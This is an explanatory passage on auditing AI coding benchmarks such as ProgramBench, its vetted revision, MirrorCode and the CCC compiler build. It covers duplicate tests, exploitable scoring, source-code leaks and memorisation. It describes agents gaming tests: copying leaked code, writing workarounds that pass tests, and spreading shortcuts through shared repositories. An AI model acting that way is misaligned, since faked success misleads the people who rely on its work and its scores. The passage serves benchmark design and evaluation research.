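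ProgramBench's design prevents some of these faults. An agent can run the original program with any command that a test uses, so it can in principle discover every expected answer. Yang, Lieret and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a revised benchmark of 50 tasks. Vetto audited the original and found duplicated tests, exploitable scoring, and problems with fairness and the agents' environments. Vetto argues that a task shouldn't give most of its credit for copying a program's superficial features.

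Duplicate tests distort partial scores. If 40 of 100 tests check the same help message in slightly different ways, a program that only prints that message scores 40%. Duplicates don't affect the main ProgramBench score, which requires a program to pass every test, but they could change the share of programs that score above 95%. A leak of the original source code into the agent's workspace would be worse, because an agent that would otherwise fail could copy the code and pass.

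For each new task, Vetto has five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts, then removes duplicates. Some agents look for leaks and weak tests, others repair them, and others try to cheat. People make the final decisions. This process should catch more faults than having a single agent write all the tests, though models trained on similar data may miss some of the same faults.

### Programs the models have already seen

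Every ProgramBench task comes from a public project, so the models may well have read the source code in training. Vetto argues that they may still be unable to reproduce it. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. For example, a model may know who an actor's mother is but fail to name the actor when given the mother's name. Similarly, a model that can read code and predict its behaviour may not be able to go from the behaviour back to the code.

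The comparison only partly fits, because the agent also receives the program's documentation, which usually names the program. A model asked to rebuild SQLite can therefore start from whatever it retained about SQLite from training, instead of working backwards from the program's behavior.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested for recall by making agents use a different programming language from the original program's. If the agents had been reproducing code from memory, their scores should have fallen. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 percentage points, and the rest hardly changed. A fall is hard to interpret, because a model may be worse at the new language. The GPT models may have improved because the rule led agents to use Python more often, in 51% of attempts instead of 36%.

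Epoch AI screened each MirrorCode program for signs that the models had memorised it. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did, so memorisation was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Epoch AI accepts that memorisation may still have helped. The screen also can't detect looser recall, where a model remembers how a certain type of program usually works, and this seems the most likely kind for CCC.

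### Shortcuts in shared code

All of these checks cover only gaming by one agent acting alone. In the large builds, agents kept reading and extending each other's code, so they could also copy each other's shortcuts. For example, if a shortcut passed CCC's tests, it entered the shared repository, where an agent in any later session could take it for accepted practice.

Other features of these projects should slow any spread of shortcuts. An agent has to come across a shortcut among a hundred thousand lines of code and recognise it as one. Reviewers can also keep shortcuts out of the shared code. Sumner's agents stopped writing elaborate workarounds within hours after he told the reviewers to reject them.

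Nobody appears to have looked for this kind of spread in the large builds. A researcher could use CCC's public history to find the earliest shortcuts and check whether agents that later edited the same files took more shortcuts than agents working elsewhere. CCC relies on GCC for start-up code, header files, assembling and linking, but this isn't necessarily a habit that spread from agent to agent. For assembling and linking, Carlini's explanation is that CCC's own assembler and linker were the last parts the agents started on and still had bugs.
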